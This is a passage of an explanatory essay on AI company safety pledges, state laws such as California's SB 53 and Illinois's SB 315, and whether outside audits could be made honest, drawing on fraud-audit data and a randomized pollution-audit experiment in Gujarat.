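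The first reason is serious, because holding a model back prevents only part of the harm if rivals will release equally dangerous models anyway. If it prevents a tenth, the harm avoided falls from nine times the loss from delay to 0.9 times, and a hold is justified only when the chance of a fault is above about 53%, rather than 10%. But the calculation depends on what a company assumes about its rivals, and each of them can make the same assumption. The same reason also applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge, although the company may have expected others to follow.

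The pledge therefore did not bind Anthropic when keeping it looked expensive. Anthropic also did not need the pledge to pause, because it held back models and postponed training in autumn 2026, after dropping the pledge. A self-imposed threshold seems to work more as a plan than as a constraint, but it is still useful if it makes the company prepare its tests and safeguards early.

The law can make a developer's published safety commitments somewhat harder to break. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and any employee may report a breach. A company that wants to depart from its framework can still weaken it first, but it must publish the change and a justification.

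### Outside audits

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as letting companies design their own safeguards while government bodies check their claims. Illinois will go further by requiring outside audits from 2028 under SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes that law as one of several state measures built around published safety frameworks.

Financial auditing is a discouraging precedent. Auditors exposed only 14% of the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. An auditor who reveals a fraud is likely to lose the client and gains no new ones. The company can therefore influence its auditor without any bribe or threat.

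An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a way to make auditors report more honestly. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and many auditors reported false readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The regulator assigned each auditor, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

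Illinois could learn from how Gujarat chose and paid its auditors and rechecked their work, but a smoke reading is easier to recheck than a judgement about whether an AI model is safe. Auditors could more reliably check narrower claims, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised, gave testers the time it had planned, and replied to every warning before release.
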